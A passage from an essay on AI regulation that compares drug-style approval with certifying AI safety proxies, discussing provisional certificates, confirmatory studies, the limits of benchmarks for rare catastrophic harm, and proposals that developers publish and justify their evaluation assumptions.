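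An AI regulator could apply the same reasoning to a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice. Developers would estimate from past use how often each kind of bad reply led to harm, predict the filter's benefit from its test results, and subtract a generous allowance for ways the proxy might be misleading. They would then follow users after release. This method is weakest at setting the size of the allowance, because developers cannot determine it from data on the proxy alone. With drugs, experts can at least base it on the biology and on similar products.

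Later confirmation may also never arrive. Many cancer drugs stayed on the market for years without evidence that they prolonged life. An AI developer might replace its model before a confirmatory study finished, then argue that a bad result no longer mattered.

A regulator can limit this risk by requiring the confirmatory study to be under way before release and making the certificate expire automatically if the results are late. It could also refuse provisional certificates for a developer's later models until the overdue study is complete. In a preliminary essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) points out that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well because their profits depend on future approvals. Frontier AI developers release models often enough for a similar threat to work. A late result would still be useful because it would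 add a pair of effects, even if nobody still used the old model. Like the METR proposal, provisional reliance suits only releases that the developer can reverse.

### Catastrophic harm

The third position is that nobody should certify a proxy for rare catastrophic harm. A high score could trigger further testing, tighter security or restricted access, but a low score would not count as proof of safety. Ruling out even a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses takes hundreds of thousands of uses. Validating a proxy also requires paired effects on the proxy and the harm, and a catastrophe should never happen often enough to supply them.

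Carpenter gives further reasons to doubt that drug-style approval would work for frontier AI. Drug regulators can identify the product, know which company makes it, and list most of the things that could go wrong. They know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. A frontier AI product is hard to define, and experts may be unable to list its possible harms, let alone assign them probabilities. Carpenter suggests that imagining scenarios may be at least as important as estimating their probabilities.

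A critic could reply that regulators have to decide about these models anyway. If no proxy can be certified, officials and developers will still look at benchmark scores, but without agreed rules, and they will come to treat a model that sets off no alarms as safe. The compute threshold shows that this danger is real. Regulators could reduce it by ordering full tests of a random sample of models that score below the trigger. This would at least show whether the quick test misses capabilities that a more thorough one finds. It would not show how either test relates to a catastrophe, and regulators should say so when they publish the results.

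Barnett and Thiergart go further and propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, including the assumption that the proxy tasks are valid, and justify them to outside experts. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

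Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule would halt frontier development whatever the test results. People who think the risk is small, or that delay would lead to many deaths, will see this as a ban that would stay in place regardless of the evidence. The experts would also have to put a number on "very high probability" without the outcome data that a statistical standard relies on.

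Barnett and Thiergart's best answer is that the evidence lacks this justification whether or not a rule requires anyone to disclose the gap. If a developer cannot explain why failing a test makes a model safe, it should not claim that the test shows safety. This argument supports publishing the assumptions and having outsiders review them. It does not by itself support an automatic halt, which also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much would be lost by delaying, and whether lesser precautions would work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* takes a more flexible approach, in which assessors decide what evidence to require based on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and what alternatives exist. They might still recommend a halt to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, but they would have to justify it on grounds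 other than a benchmark score.
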